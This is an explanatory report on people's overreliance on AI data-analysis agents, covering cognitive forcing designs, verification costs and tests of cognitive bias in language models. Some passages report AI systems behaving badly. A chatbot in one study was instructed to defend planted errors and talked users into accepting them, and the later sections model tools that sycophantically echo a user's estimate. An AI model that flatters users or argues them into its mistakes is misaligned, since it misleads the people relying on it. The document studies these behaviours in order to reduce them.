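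Two novices who tried to read all of the agent's work closely still scored just 38% each on validity. In a separate exercise without AI, all 20 participants reviewed a flawed analysis. The text stated that the analysis left out people who had not adopted a certain tool, and 70% objected, but nobody noticed that the text discussed a negative correlation when the figures were practically zero. People seem to be much better at judging whether a written claim is sensible than at comparing it with the numbers beside it. Recomputing a number forces them to make that comparison.

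Good intentions can't reliably replace a list of checks. Before the session, participants rated how involved they usually are when they work with an agent. Seven of the 12 novices rated themselves as more involved than the researchers then observed, and none rated themselves as less involved. The unfamiliar task may explain part of this gap, because the ratings were about their normal work.

### Habits that go with overreliance

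Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in what people do with the mouse and keyboard. They logged 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, and they measured how far those errors affected each person's work. Software then divided the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. Five patterns were linked to overreliance:

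| Behaviour | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times, sometimes editing afterwards |
| Starting | Did not show the pattern | Read the task closely first |
| Consulting the chatbot | Went back to it for each small decision | Read its answer, then worked alone |
| Editing | Moved large blocks of text | Corrected particular passages |
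| Doubting | Hesitated, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Did not show the pattern |

The last pattern is the most relevant to a manager who doubts a figure. Participants who asked the chatbot about a suspected error felt they were checking its work, but its reply could persuade them to accept the error. One participant disagreed with the chatbot's ranking, discussed the reasons with it and was convinced. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, and only nine people showed this pattern, so it may be less common in ordinary use. Even so, the manager would do better to check the figure against the customer file than to ask the chatbot whether it is sure.

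None of the three tasks was a data analysis, and each pattern appeared in only one or two of them. The patterns are also correlations. People short of time may both paste more and check less. If so, discouraging pasting would not improve their checking.

### Having an AI do the checking

Two participants in the hiring-assessment study asked agents to review the work, but both submitted complete notebooks without learning that their models were circular. The researchers, who used AI to help with grading, had to correct 15 of its 160 scores, mostly because it had overlooked the same flaw.

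Adding AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges that made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes. The review also notes that human peer reviewers find fewer errors than people assume, so a human check can miss errors too.

AI reviewers seem good at comparing code with its description. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists credited them with finding discrepancies in the code behind published papers, including an issue that human reviewers had missed. But *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites an exercise in which AI-led teams were substantially worse at identifying coding and data errors, especially when the code was based on a mistaken idea of how to handle the data.

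Yan and colleagues built software that checks each of an agent's operations against the data, for example by rejecting a filter for a value that doesn't occur. Errors in transforming the data fell to 3.7% of delivered answers, from 12.4% with DS-STAR, the agent from the 580 failed tasks. Errors in choosing which data to include fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. These results suggest letting software check the transformations and having the manager check which data were included. The manager could have the tool list every row it dropped, with the reason, and then judge whether those rows should have been dropped.

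The manager should still check the arithmetic. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), 57% of wrong answers came from faulty implementation, 31% from a wrong plan and only 11% from selecting the wrong data. The two studies used different tasks and categories, so a firm can't use either to predict its own mix of errors.

### What checking costs

Checking can use up the time that the tool saved. One of the biologists spent 24 minutes on failed scripts and corrections before getting a view in which to inspect the agent's work. In a survey reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 18% of the 67 people who described what took up their time with coding agents mentioned verifying output, and some said this could take longer than the agent had saved. This was not typical, since the median reported saving was nine hours a week, but that figure excluded time spent on colleagues'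 work. More than half of the respondents had dealt with material they suspected a colleague had generated with AI, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week.

Published estimates of the time AI saves often leave out the time spent checking its work. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports that a tool cut the time needed to label 150 interview transcripts by about 94%, from 450 minutes to 25. The calculation omits verification because human labels need it too. If checking took two minutes per transcript, it would add 300 minutes either way, and the saving would fall to 57% (325 minutes instead of 750). A team that had never checked its human labels would save only 28% (325 minutes instead of 450).

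People may also check less as they get used to a tool. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found that their work had shifted towards verification overall, but some said they had become less cautious. One remembered doing much more fact-checking six months earlier.

Skipping checks is a real saving only if no errors get through. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that was given an exaggerated account of the drafter's reliability finished sooner but let wrong figures reach the client. The paper recommends reporting a break-even cost, which is how much an error must cost to justify the extra checking.

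### Choosing what to check

The manager can use the same idea to choose between checks:

break-even cost = cost of the check / chance that it prevents a mistake

Suppose the manager's time costs $60 an hour.

| Check | Cost | Chance of preventing a mistake | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the rows and cancellations (5 minutes) | $5 | 1 in 50 | $250 |
| Do all six checks (2 hours) | $120 | 1 in 10 | $1,200 |
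| Have a colleague repeat the analysis (2 days) | $960 | 1 in 8 | $7,680 |

A mistake in a chart for a team meeting might cost $100, which doesn't justify any of these checks. The discount offer that lost $3,300 would have justified all six, and a decision about the price of every subscription probably justifies two days of a colleague's time. The chances in the table are invented, but the manager can replace them by recording what past checks found.

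*The AQuA Book*, a UK government guide to assuring the quality of analysis, similarly calls for a proportionate approach. An early draft of its chapter on *Proportionality* tied the amount of checking to an analysis's size, complexity and potential effect, and required the checker to be independent of the analyst. An AI agent reviewing its own work would not meet that requirement.

Ease of checking can matter as much as the stakes. If the tool lists 300 customers who seem to have two accounts each, the manager can look up ten pairs in a few minutes, but can't look up the effect of the price rise. When an answer is both important and hard to check, the manager can ask for it in parts, starting with the number of customers and cancellations in each group and moving on to the estimate only once those counts are right. Two participants in the hiring-assessment study worked in small steps for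 this reason, and one said that a large amount of code delivered at once was hard to understand, let alone fix.

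## Building tools that make users check their own reasoning

The checks on the price-rise figure help only if the manager remembers to do them. A designer can build some of them into the tool, so that the manager has to stop and think at a particular moment. The designs differ in when they interrupt users and what users then have to do. Most of them also have a drawback that is easy to miss because it affects users when the tool is right.

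### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of it with AI advice. In the study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, and for each meal they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one with little carbohydrate.

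Each person worked through two blocks of 13 meals under different conditions. One condition had no AI. In others, the AI's suggestion appeared at once with a short explanation. In the forcing conditions, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
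|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter overall and did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people using a forcing design still found the right ingredient much less often than people who had no AI.

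Overall accuracy hardly changed, and since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt slightly when the AI was right. Three in four suggestions were right, so the averages imply that people who saw the suggestion at once were correct on (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75, or 72%, of the meals where the AI was right. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives 67%. Forcing therefore gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost 5 when it was right. If the AI is right a share r of the time, forcing improves accuracy when

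0.19(1 − r) > 0.05r

Forcing users to check their own reasoning raises accuracy when the tool is right less than about 79% of the time. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. The estimate is rough because the difference in overall accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. But it suggests a firm with a very accurate tool should force these checks only for decisions where following a wrong answer does far more harm than missing a right one.

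People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more difficult. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, though both differences could be due to chance. Ratings like these are a poor way to choose a design, because people who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, did worse on the meals where it was wrong.

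Forcing helped people more if they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people low in this trait are also more likely to overrely on AI. Forcing may therefore do the least for the people who most need it. A later trial described in *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested three forcing designs on 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence using an AI's recommendations. None of the designs reduced the bias that the recommendations caused, and people low in need for cognition were especially unresponsive.

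For the meal experiment, the researchers recruited online workers for a session of about 15 minutes. They excluded 49 of the 260 participants for repeatedly replacing ingredients that weren't on the plate, so many of these workers were probably making little effort. A retention manager has more reason to care about the answer, but also more knowledge to use without being forced to.

### Asking what the user expects

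Another design has people state what they expect to find before they see any results. The manager might see the question, "How many of last month's 200 cancellations do you think the price rise caused?" The manager types 60, and the tool later shows its own estimate of 30 next to that number. This record lets the manager see the disagreement and look for the reason, when it would otherwise be easy to look at 30 and feel that it was the expected answer all along.

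The most relevant evidence is Koonchanok and colleagues' 2023 chart experiment, which shows that stating an expectation can protect people from reading too much into noisy data. The charts came without an AI's interpretation, so the experiment doesn't show that stating an expectation also protects people from a persuasive report. In the meal experiment, one forcing group committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and this worked about as well as making people wait.

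Stating an expectation takes a few seconds and lets the firm measure how far the manager moves towards the tool's answer, which researchers call the weight of advice. A designer could record this measure for every question to learn whether people are ignoring the tool or copying it.

To avoid sycophancy, the designer can store the expectation outside the conversation and show it only after the analysis is complete.

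It is harder to stop people from checking only the results that surprise them. A manager who expected 60 would question the tool's first estimate of 30, but probably not its later, less accurate estimate of 50. An interface that suggests extra checks only when an estimate is far from what the user expected would not have helped the manager catch that error. It should suggest the same checks when the estimate is close to what the user expected.

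### Questions and criticism in place of reassurance

Stating an expected number doesn't help a manager who can't tell whether the tool's method makes sense, so some designs ask about the method. Coding agents often present a plan for the user to read and approve before work starts. People can approve a plan as carelessly as they accept an answer, so Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether questions about the plan would make people review it more carefully.

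Suppose the tool plans to collect the exit comments of customers who cancelled, count those that mention the price, and report that number as the cancellations caused by the price rise. A question about assumptions would have the user identify the assumption behind the last step from a few choices, such as that customers who mention the price left because of it. A what-if question would have the user consider how the result would change if the tool counted only comments that gave the price as the main reason.

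In the experiment, 214 people in the UK and US reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five workplace writing tasks, one of which involved analysing product reviews. Three of the five drafts contained planted errors. Each person got questions about assumptions, what-if questions, both or neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the draft, and the researchers marked whether that person had noticed the error or accepted a sound draft.

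People with assumption questions overrelied on the AI least, and those with what-if questions did so most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in overreliance, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that assumption questions are better than no questions. Asking both kinds had no clear benefit. The questions didn't make the tasks feel noticeably more demanding. Users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is another reason to be wary of choosing a design by its ratings.

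In the raw data, the group with only assumption questions gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the group with both assumption and what-if questions, the group with no questions, and the group with only what-if questions. Confusingly, a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and tasks exactly reverses this order. In that model, the group with only assumption questions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that the group with no questions had.

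The model also reverses which drafts were harder to judge. Feedback on the flawed drafts was less accurate in the raw data but more accurate in the model. This may be because the model predicted inaccurate rather than accurate feedback, and the paper describes its results the wrong way round. If so, assumption questions did better than no questions. However, Ghosh and colleagues interpret the result as lower accuracy, and only reanalyzing the data could settle the matter.

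The groups may also have differed by the end. The researchers assigned people in rotation, but 60 people finished in the group without questions and only 45 in the group with assumption questions. If the missing 15 were the least patient, the remaining 45 would look more careful than they should. But impatience may not explain the gap, because 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both kinds of question.

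A related design puts a short criticism, which researchers call a provocation, next to the tool's answer. For example, a ranking of branches might appear with the note "This list doesn't account for how many customers each branch has." A provocation is quicker to deal with than a question because it needs no reply, but that also makes it easier to skip.

The tool can also ask about the facts of the case. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, describe an agent that diagnoses technical faults such as a water pump that sometimes fails to start. It keeps a list of possible causes, each with a weight for how plausible it seems. It then thinks of an observation that would count against the leading cause, and asks the user whether they have seen it. If the user suggests a cause, the agent treats it as one more possibility to test. After each informative answer, it updates every weight:

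new weight = old weight × factor / sum of (old weight × factor) over all causes

The factor is above 1 if the answer fits the cause and below 1 if it doesn't. If the user can't answer, the weights stay the same.

Suppose the tool starts with a weight of 0.6 on the price rise, 0.3 on the high number of recent joiners and 0.1 on something else. It asks whether long-standing customers on the new price cancel more often than those on the old price. The manager checks and finds that 60 of the 4,000 customers in each group cancelled. Multiplying the weights by factors of 0.4, 1.6 and 1 gives 0.24, 0.48 and 0.10, and dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.29, 0.59 and 0.12, so the number of recent joiners replaces the price rise as the leading explanation. The weights are rough judgments of plausibility, so 0.59 doesn't mean a 59% probability.

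Marozzo and Liò evaluated the agent on cases from 303 online forum threads, with another program playing the user, so their experiment can't show whether such questions make people reason better. A simulated user answers from the thread, while a manager who blames the price rise may remember only the angry customers. The quality of the questions also matters. Marozzo and Liò cite earlier research on medical diagnosis in which simply telling language models to ask questions could make them perform worse.

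### The case for each option

Questions about facts can't settle a choice between two defensible methods. In the coin-flip trial, the agent argued honestly for one option at each choice, and analysts usually took it. According to KIberblick, the researchers propose that agents either give the best argument for every option or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They also recommend that agents point out each choice during the work, because analysts can't weigh an alternative they haven't noticed.

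The tool might stop before counting the firm's cancellations and explain both definitions. Counting customers on the day they ask to leave shows their reaction to the price rise sooner, while counting them when their paid period ends matches the loss of revenue. This explanation gives the manager a reason for choosing either definition. The first gives 40 cancellations and the second gives 25, so the choice determines whether the directors reverse the price rise.

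The trial supports this proposal only indirectly, because no group received both arguments. The evidence for asking analysts for their view first is a little stronger. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent disagreed kept it 40% of the time, while across all choices, analysts went against the agent only 14% of the time. But these analysts chose to state a preference, and probably had firmer views than the others. Even they usually gave way, so asking for a view first is unlikely to be enough.

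Presenting both sides can also create a false balance. If one method is clearly wrong, a well-written case for it could mislead a manager who would otherwise have followed good advice. The tool should offer two cases only when both methods are defensible, and indicate clearly when the evidence favours one. Someone still has to decide which methods are defensible, and if the model does, its tendency to favour certain methods will again influence what the manager sees.

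The model may also favour one option by listing it first or arguing for it more skilfully. A designer could put the options in random order and have a separate copy of the model write the case for each one. Neither step guarantees balance, but both are easy to implement.

Reading two arguments for every choice would be tedious, and most choices don't matter enough to justify it. The tool could run the analysis both ways first and present the arguments only if the results fall on opposite sides of the directors' threshold. Other choices, such as one between 20 and 25 cancellations, could go in a footnote.

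Turner suggests a version that analysts can set up themselves, with a file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts work. They can instruct the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This is one analyst's untested suggestion, but it takes minutes to try. KIberblick adds that teams should record which alternatives the agent raised and which a person examined. A director reading the final recommendation could then see how much thought went into each choice.

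### Steps the user can edit and explanations worth reading

An interface that divides the analysis into steps gives the manager a place to make these choices. At each step, it shows what the tool will do and what it is assuming, and the manager can change either. For the price-rise analysis, the screen might show this:

| Step | Assumption | Result so far | Possible edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the data | Delete customers with no price on record | 9,980 customers, 180 cancellations | Keep all 10,000 customers |
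| Define a cancellation | Count it on the day of the request | 180 cancellations | Count it when the paid period ends |
| Choose the comparison | Everyone on the new price against everyone on the old | 5,980 and 4,000 customers | Leave out recent joiners |
| Estimate the effect | The groups would otherwise cancel at the same rate | Hidden until the other steps are settled | Test the method on an earlier month |

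The first row already shows that 20 cancellations have disappeared. In a finished report, the manager would have had to look for them.

*AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were better at checking and directing the results of a data analysis when the task was divided into editable goals and assumptions. That research is closer to the manager's situation than the experiments with meals or writing. But a list of steps is also a plan, and the manager can click through it without reading it.

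Whether people read an explanation seems to depend on how much work it saves them. The same paper summarises five studies with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Explanations that don't make checking easier may increase acceptance of wrong answers. A manager who sees 300 lines of well-commented code may take them as a sign of competence and accept the result without checking it.

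The tool should make the most important checks quick. If it reports "Twenty customers deleted because they have no price on record" and links to those 20 rows, the manager can check the deletion in a minute. A paragraph about the tool's approach to missing data is in a sense more informative, but the manager would have to reconstruct the cleaning step to find out whether it was right. For the same reason, showing a few of the exit comments behind each category is better than describing how the model sorted them.

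Leaving part of the answer for the user to complete is less promising. In one study cited in *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it further. A complete solution gives the user more to check, and the missing part of a partial one may contain the mistake.

Editable steps also make it easy to adjust an analysis until the result looks right. A manager who sees the estimate fall from 50 to 30 after one edit may undo the edit. The table therefore hides the estimate until the manager has settled the earlier steps. The tool should also save each change, including those made after the estimate appears. A determined manager could still start again, but the saved record would show it.

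### Warnings aimed at a particular bias

The designs so far interrupt people the same way whatever mistake they are about to make. A tool could instead look for signs of a particular bias. Suppose the manager writes, "The price rise is driving people away. List the customers who will leave next month and tell me which branch is worst."

Before running anything, the tool points out that the request assumes the price rise affected cancellations, and offers to test whether it did. The manager accepts. The tool then flags 1,140 customers and, before showing their names, asks how many out of every 100 will probably leave. The manager types 80. The tool responds that in past months about 14 out of every 100 flagged customers left, compared with 2 out of every 100 customers overall. Next to the worst branch, it shows that 3 of 40 customers cancelled, and that about two of the firm's 50 small branches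 would do at least that badly by chance.

A simple program could trigger two of these three messages. It can check whether a list of flagged customers comes with an overall cancellation rate, and whether a ranking includes groups below a minimum size. Detecting a leading question requires a judgment about language, so a model would have to do it and would sometimes be wrong. For example, "Why did cancellations rise after the price increase?" may be a leading question, or the manager may already have good evidence that they rose.

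The tool can fix some problems without interrupting the manager. For example, it can automatically put "3 of 40" beside every branch, so nobody has to answer a question about sample size. This approach might also work for leading prompts, since Dubois and colleagues found that answers were less sycophantic when a separate model turned the user's statement into a question, which took no effort from the user. But rewriting a manager's question can change its meaning, so the tool should show the new version. The question about the 100 customers is the one most worth putting to the manager, who has to see the gap between 80 and 14 before deciding what the list is worth.

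The experiments with meals, plans and charts didn't test warnings like these, so one can only infer how well they would work. They might help, because they give specific numbers and are quick to read, and people reason better with counts than with percentages. But people in the classic experiments knew the base rate and still neglected it, so they may also neglect a message that only displays "2%".

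*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) suggests that it is also useful to ask users exactly what they want to estimate. The researchers gave AI agents data on an exposure that harmed health and varied how clearly the prompt signalled the right analysis. One version said the aim was to estimate the exposure's total effect on disease. Another added that follow-up visits and medication use happened after the exposure, as a hint not to adjust for them. The paper concludes that framing effects on agents may be smaller when the user knows the right analysis and tells the agent what it is.

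The hint matters because adjusting for something that the cause itself changed can hide the effect. Suppose the firm randomly gives 1,000 customers a new price and leaves another 1,000 on the old one:

| | New price | Old price |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who complain | 200 | 100 |
| Of whom cancel | 20 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Customers who don't complain | 800 | 900 |
| Of whom cancel | 8 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
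| All cancellations | 28 | 19 |

The new price causes nine extra cancellations by making more people unhappy enough to complain. This effect disappears if the tool compares complainers only with complainers and everyone else only with everyone else. The table looks just like the earlier one about the redesigned email, where splitting customers by when they joined was correct. But customers joined before the email and complained after the price changed, and the totals don't show that order. A tool could display a question that a manager with no statistical training could answer: "Do you want all the cancellations the new price caused, including those that followed a complaint?"

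The experiment tested agents, so it doesn't show whether managers would answer such questions correctly. A wrong answer would do more harm than no answer if the agent treated it as an instruction from someone who knew the data.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Bias it addresses | Evidence | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing a pause or a first answer | Automation bias | Overreliance fell from 64% to 48% in the meal experiment, but forcing failed in the psychiatric one | A click, a choice or a 30-second wait for every answer |
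| Stating an expectation | Anchoring, reading too much into noise | Better conclusions from charts, without an AI's interpretation | One estimate per question |
| Questions about the plan | Automation bias | Assumption questions beat what-if questions, but not clearly no questions | Several questions per plan, with no measurable rise in workload |
| The case for each option | Anchoring on the tool's first suggestion | A proposal, with indirect support from the coin-flip trial | Two arguments to read for each important choice |
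| Editable steps and quick checks | Automation bias | Better checking in data analysis; explanations helped only when checking was easier than solving | A decision at each step |
| Warnings about base rates, small samples and leading questions | Base-rate neglect, sample-size neglect, confirmation bias | Indirect | Low if warnings are rare |

For the firm, I would start with the quick checks and automatic counts. They take the manager almost no effort when the tool is right, and they remain useful even if the manager ignores everything else. I would add the expectation box for questions that lead to a decision, and keep two-sided arguments for choices that could change the decision. The evidence for a compulsory wait is better than for most of these, but the manager might ask the tool 40 questions in a day, and waiting 30 seconds each time would take 20 minutes.

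### Whether people stop noticing

People who stop to think about a prompt in the first week may click through it without thinking by the tenth. The published trials offer little evidence on this, because the meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the one on plans about an hour, and neither followed people back to their jobs. *AI Watchdog* also notes that forcing's advantage over explanations was found in tasks with a single decision, whereas a conversation with an agent can involve dozens.

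Ghosh and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with generative AI were less likely to change their opinion of a draft after reviewing it. This is mildly worrying because these people may have stopped looking closely, but they may also have judged the draft better the first time. The result concerns experience with AI tools, not the prompts.

People probably take a prompt seriously for longer if it often turns out to matter. Suppose the firm's staff make 200 requests a month and 10 of them contain a serious mistake. If the tool interrupts every request, 19 out of 20 interruptions are pointless. If it interrupts only when it detects a problem, catches 8 of the 10 mistakes and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 190 requests, there are 27 interruptions, and 8 of them (30%) matter. Staff get no warning about two of the mistakes, but they have far more reason to read the warnings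 they do get. This is the same calculation as for the flagged customers, with mistakes in place of cancellations.

Facts about the data, such as a branch with 40 customers or 20 deleted rows, are a safer trigger for interrupting users than the model's uncertainty. Ibrahim and colleagues describe adaptive explanations that give reasons for alternative answers when the AI's confidence is low and explain only the top answer when it is high. But they also point out that language models can't reliably express their own uncertainty. A confident mistake would therefore go through without a warning, and people are most likely to accept mistakes of that kind.

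Changing the content of the prompt may help too. People learn to answer "Are you sure?" without reading it because the answer is always the same, so the tool could instead ask a question that requires them to look at the data, such as "Was it right to leave out these 20 customers?" The tool can also record what people do next. If they open the rows after half the warnings in January but after almost none in June, they may have stopped checking, or they may have learned to prevent the problem. To find out which, the firm could occasionally put a known error in a practice analysis, after telling staff that it does this, and see whether they still catch it.

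## Testing whether a tool amplifies or reduces bias

A firm that adds warnings and expectation boxes to its tool still has to find out whether they work, and whether the tool made its managers more or less biased before they were added. The model alone is easiest to test, because a program can ask it the same question hundreds of times overnight.

### The model on its own

Some tests use problems with a known correct answer. Others use two versions of a question that differ only in something that shouldn't matter, such as an irrelevant number, to see whether the answer changes.

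In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from 2022 to 2024 on problems that psychologists originally used on people. Each model answered each question 100 times. Ten of the questions concerned beliefs, including three on sample size and one each on base rates and anchoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly right on all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. Smaller and older models usually did worse, with Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly right on five and Gemini 1.0 Pro on two.

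Six other questions concerned preferences, such as how much worse a loss feels than an equal gain. On these the pattern reversed, and larger models answered more like people. A tool could therefore correctly estimate how many customers will leave but still recommend an overly cautious response.

A test clearly needs more than one question per bias, because the models often got a given question either right every time or wrong every time. GPT-4 always got two of the sample-size questions right and always made the usual human mistake on the third. Claude 3 Opus always got all three right but never solved the base-rate question.

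Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *The Bias is in the Details*, collecting 2.8 million responses from 45 models. They worked with psychologists to write 220 new scenarios covering eight biases, filled in the names and numbers in 25 ways, and wrote each prompt at five levels of detail. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5.

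Some of those answers may not have been mistakes. In one example, an electrician and a therapist are in a room, one wearing overalls and the other dress trousers. The researchers count it as biased to say that the person in dress trousers is the therapist, because either could be. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence, and by Bayes' rule the stereotyped answer is more likely to be correct. Models scored especially badly on this type of bias, which may be partly due to the scoring. An example about framing is a better test. One surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. A model that prefers the second is wrong, because the first succeeds 89% of the time.

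### What size, detail and reasoning change

Larger models were less biased in Knipper and colleagues' test, up to a point. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57% with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 31% with 32 billion, and was still 31% with 72 billion.

More detailed prompts slightly reduced the average share of biased answers, from 39% with the barest prompts to about 35% with the fullest. The share fell from 53% to 45% for framing and from 39% to 36% for anchoring. But it rose from 33% to 46% for the tendency to blame behaviour on character when circumstances might explain it. The extra detail may have drawn attention to the misleading part of the story.

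Telling a model to reason without bias is less dependable. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such an instruction made three older models slightly worse on a group of judgment biases that includes anchoring and base-rate neglect. Bini and colleagues had modest success asking the model to think like a rational investor, but adding a step-by-step procedure or a summary of known human biases did not help.

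*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were no less biased than similar models that answer at once. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. The study tested seven models, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 decision problems. An irrelevant number moved the answers towards it by an average of 16% of the response scale.

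Framing also moved the models' answers by 34% of the scale, but in the opposite direction from people's. Knipper and colleagues had found that reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models of similar size. Both results could be right, because Knipper and colleagues counted only answers biased in the human direction. A model that overcorrects would look unbiased by that measure, so a firm should count errors in both directions.

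Kraishan's test was limited because it used only five problems per bias and GPT-5.1 did about the same small amount of reasoning however much the researcher allowed. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five anchoring problems, but only by about 1.5% of the scale, which could be due to chance.

### Current models and memorised problems

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on base-rate problems that had newly written stories and gave the base rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. All the models scored close to perfect. In a small pilot that put the figures into a story, GPT-4o-mini missed the correct answer by an average of 11 percentage points and the small open model Qwen3-8B by 30, both without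 step-by-step reasoning. The pilot did not include the newest models.

To test for anchoring, Jhang showed each model a number that supposedly came from a random-number generator and was either 50% above the true answer or a third below it. On a scale where 0 means the numbers had no effect and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the numbers did, Qwen3-8B scored 0.95, while GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored low. But GPT-6.1-Sol seems to have already learned many of the facts, which makes anchoring difficult, whereas it could not have learned the effect of a firm's price rise in advance.

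The tests by Jhang, Kraishan, and Knipper and colleagues do not cover sample-size neglect. Bini and colleagues provide the most direct evidence here, but the models they tested are now old.

A model may also score well on textbook problems because it has memorised them, since the problem about engineers and lawyers appears in many books and web pages. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for memorised questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that developers use to compare models. Rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 percentage points on average, and 72.5% of the questions produced signs of memorisation. MMLU doesn't test cognitive biases, so these figures can't be applied directly to the problems here.

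Jhang used new stories, so memory is an unlikely explanation for the newest models' success with base rates. However, a problem that states all three rates leaves out the hardest part, which is recognizing that the calculation is needed. A retention manager who asks "Which customers are about to leave?" gives none of the rates, and even a tool that can do the calculation may not mention that it is needed.

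The firm can test this by uploading its file of 200 leavers and only 200 stayers, asking which customers will leave, and recording whether the tool's reply includes a question about the actual cancellation rate. Twenty runs would be better than one, because answers vary. Some runs should begin with a few ordinary messages, since Weerasekara and colleagues found that conversation can change a model's bias. In their test, it increased the planning fallacy (the tendency to expect projects to finish too soon) in all eight models, but had little effect on anchoring.

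### How the tool's error reaches the user

A model can be more biased than people without making its users more biased. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested three older models on a game in which a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. The models shifted their orders toward recent demand much more than people had in earlier experiments. Liu, Chen and Zhong call this amplification, but nobody in the study used the models' advice. Whether the advice would have made someone's orders worse depends on how much weight they gave it.

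If a person gives the tool's answer a weight of w, between 0 and 1, then

joint answer = (1 − w) × person's answer + w × tool's answer

Subtracting the truth from every answer gives the same relation for errors:

joint error = (1 − w) × person's error + w × tool's error

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used the first formula to combine people's estimates with an algorithm's.

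Suppose 14% of flagged customers will leave, the manager thinks 60% will, and w is 0.7. Alone, the manager is 46 points too high.

| Tool's answer | Joint answer | Joint error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 4 points |
| 14% (correct) | 28% | 14 points |
| 60% | 60% | 46 points |
| 80% | 74% | 60 points |

The correct tool removes most of the manager's error, while the tool that swaps the two conditional probabilities and outputs 80% adds 14 points to it. Any output above 60% would make this manager's estimate less accurate, and w affects only the size of the added error.

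In the first row of the table, a tool that wrongly predicts that nobody will leave brings the manager closer to the truth than the correct tool does, because its error partly cancels the manager's. A firm that tested managers only when they were using the tool might choose the worse tool, and would regret it once the managers' own estimates improved.

So far the tool's answer has not depended on the manager's. Suppose now that the manager writes, "I think most of these customers are leaving. How many will?", and the tool's answer moves a share s of the way from the truth towards the manager's estimate. The tool's error is then s times the manager's, and

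joint error = person's error × [1 − w × (1 − s)]

If s is 0, the manager ends up at 28%, as before. If s is 0.5, the tool's estimate is 37% and the manager ends up at 44%. If s is 1, the tool's estimate is 60%, which does nothing to correct the manager's error, though the manager may feel more certain. The error grows only if the tool's estimate is further off than the manager's was.

A test with neutral wording would miss this tool's fault, since the tool gives 14% whenever nobody suggests an answer. The fault appears only when people write their own prompts, so testing the model and the manager separately isn't enough. The fault also preserves disagreement within the firm. If a second manager expects only 5% to leave, a tool that echoes each manager leaves the 55-point gap between them unchanged, while an independent tool shrinks it to about 17 points.

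Different behavior can also produce the same average weight. A w of 0.7 might mean that every manager moves 70% of the way to the tool's answer, or that seven in ten copy the tool and three ignore it. With the correct tool, the average answer is 28% in both cases. But the $5 discount pays off only if more than a third of the flagged customers are leaving, so no manager would offer it in the first case and three in ten would in the second.

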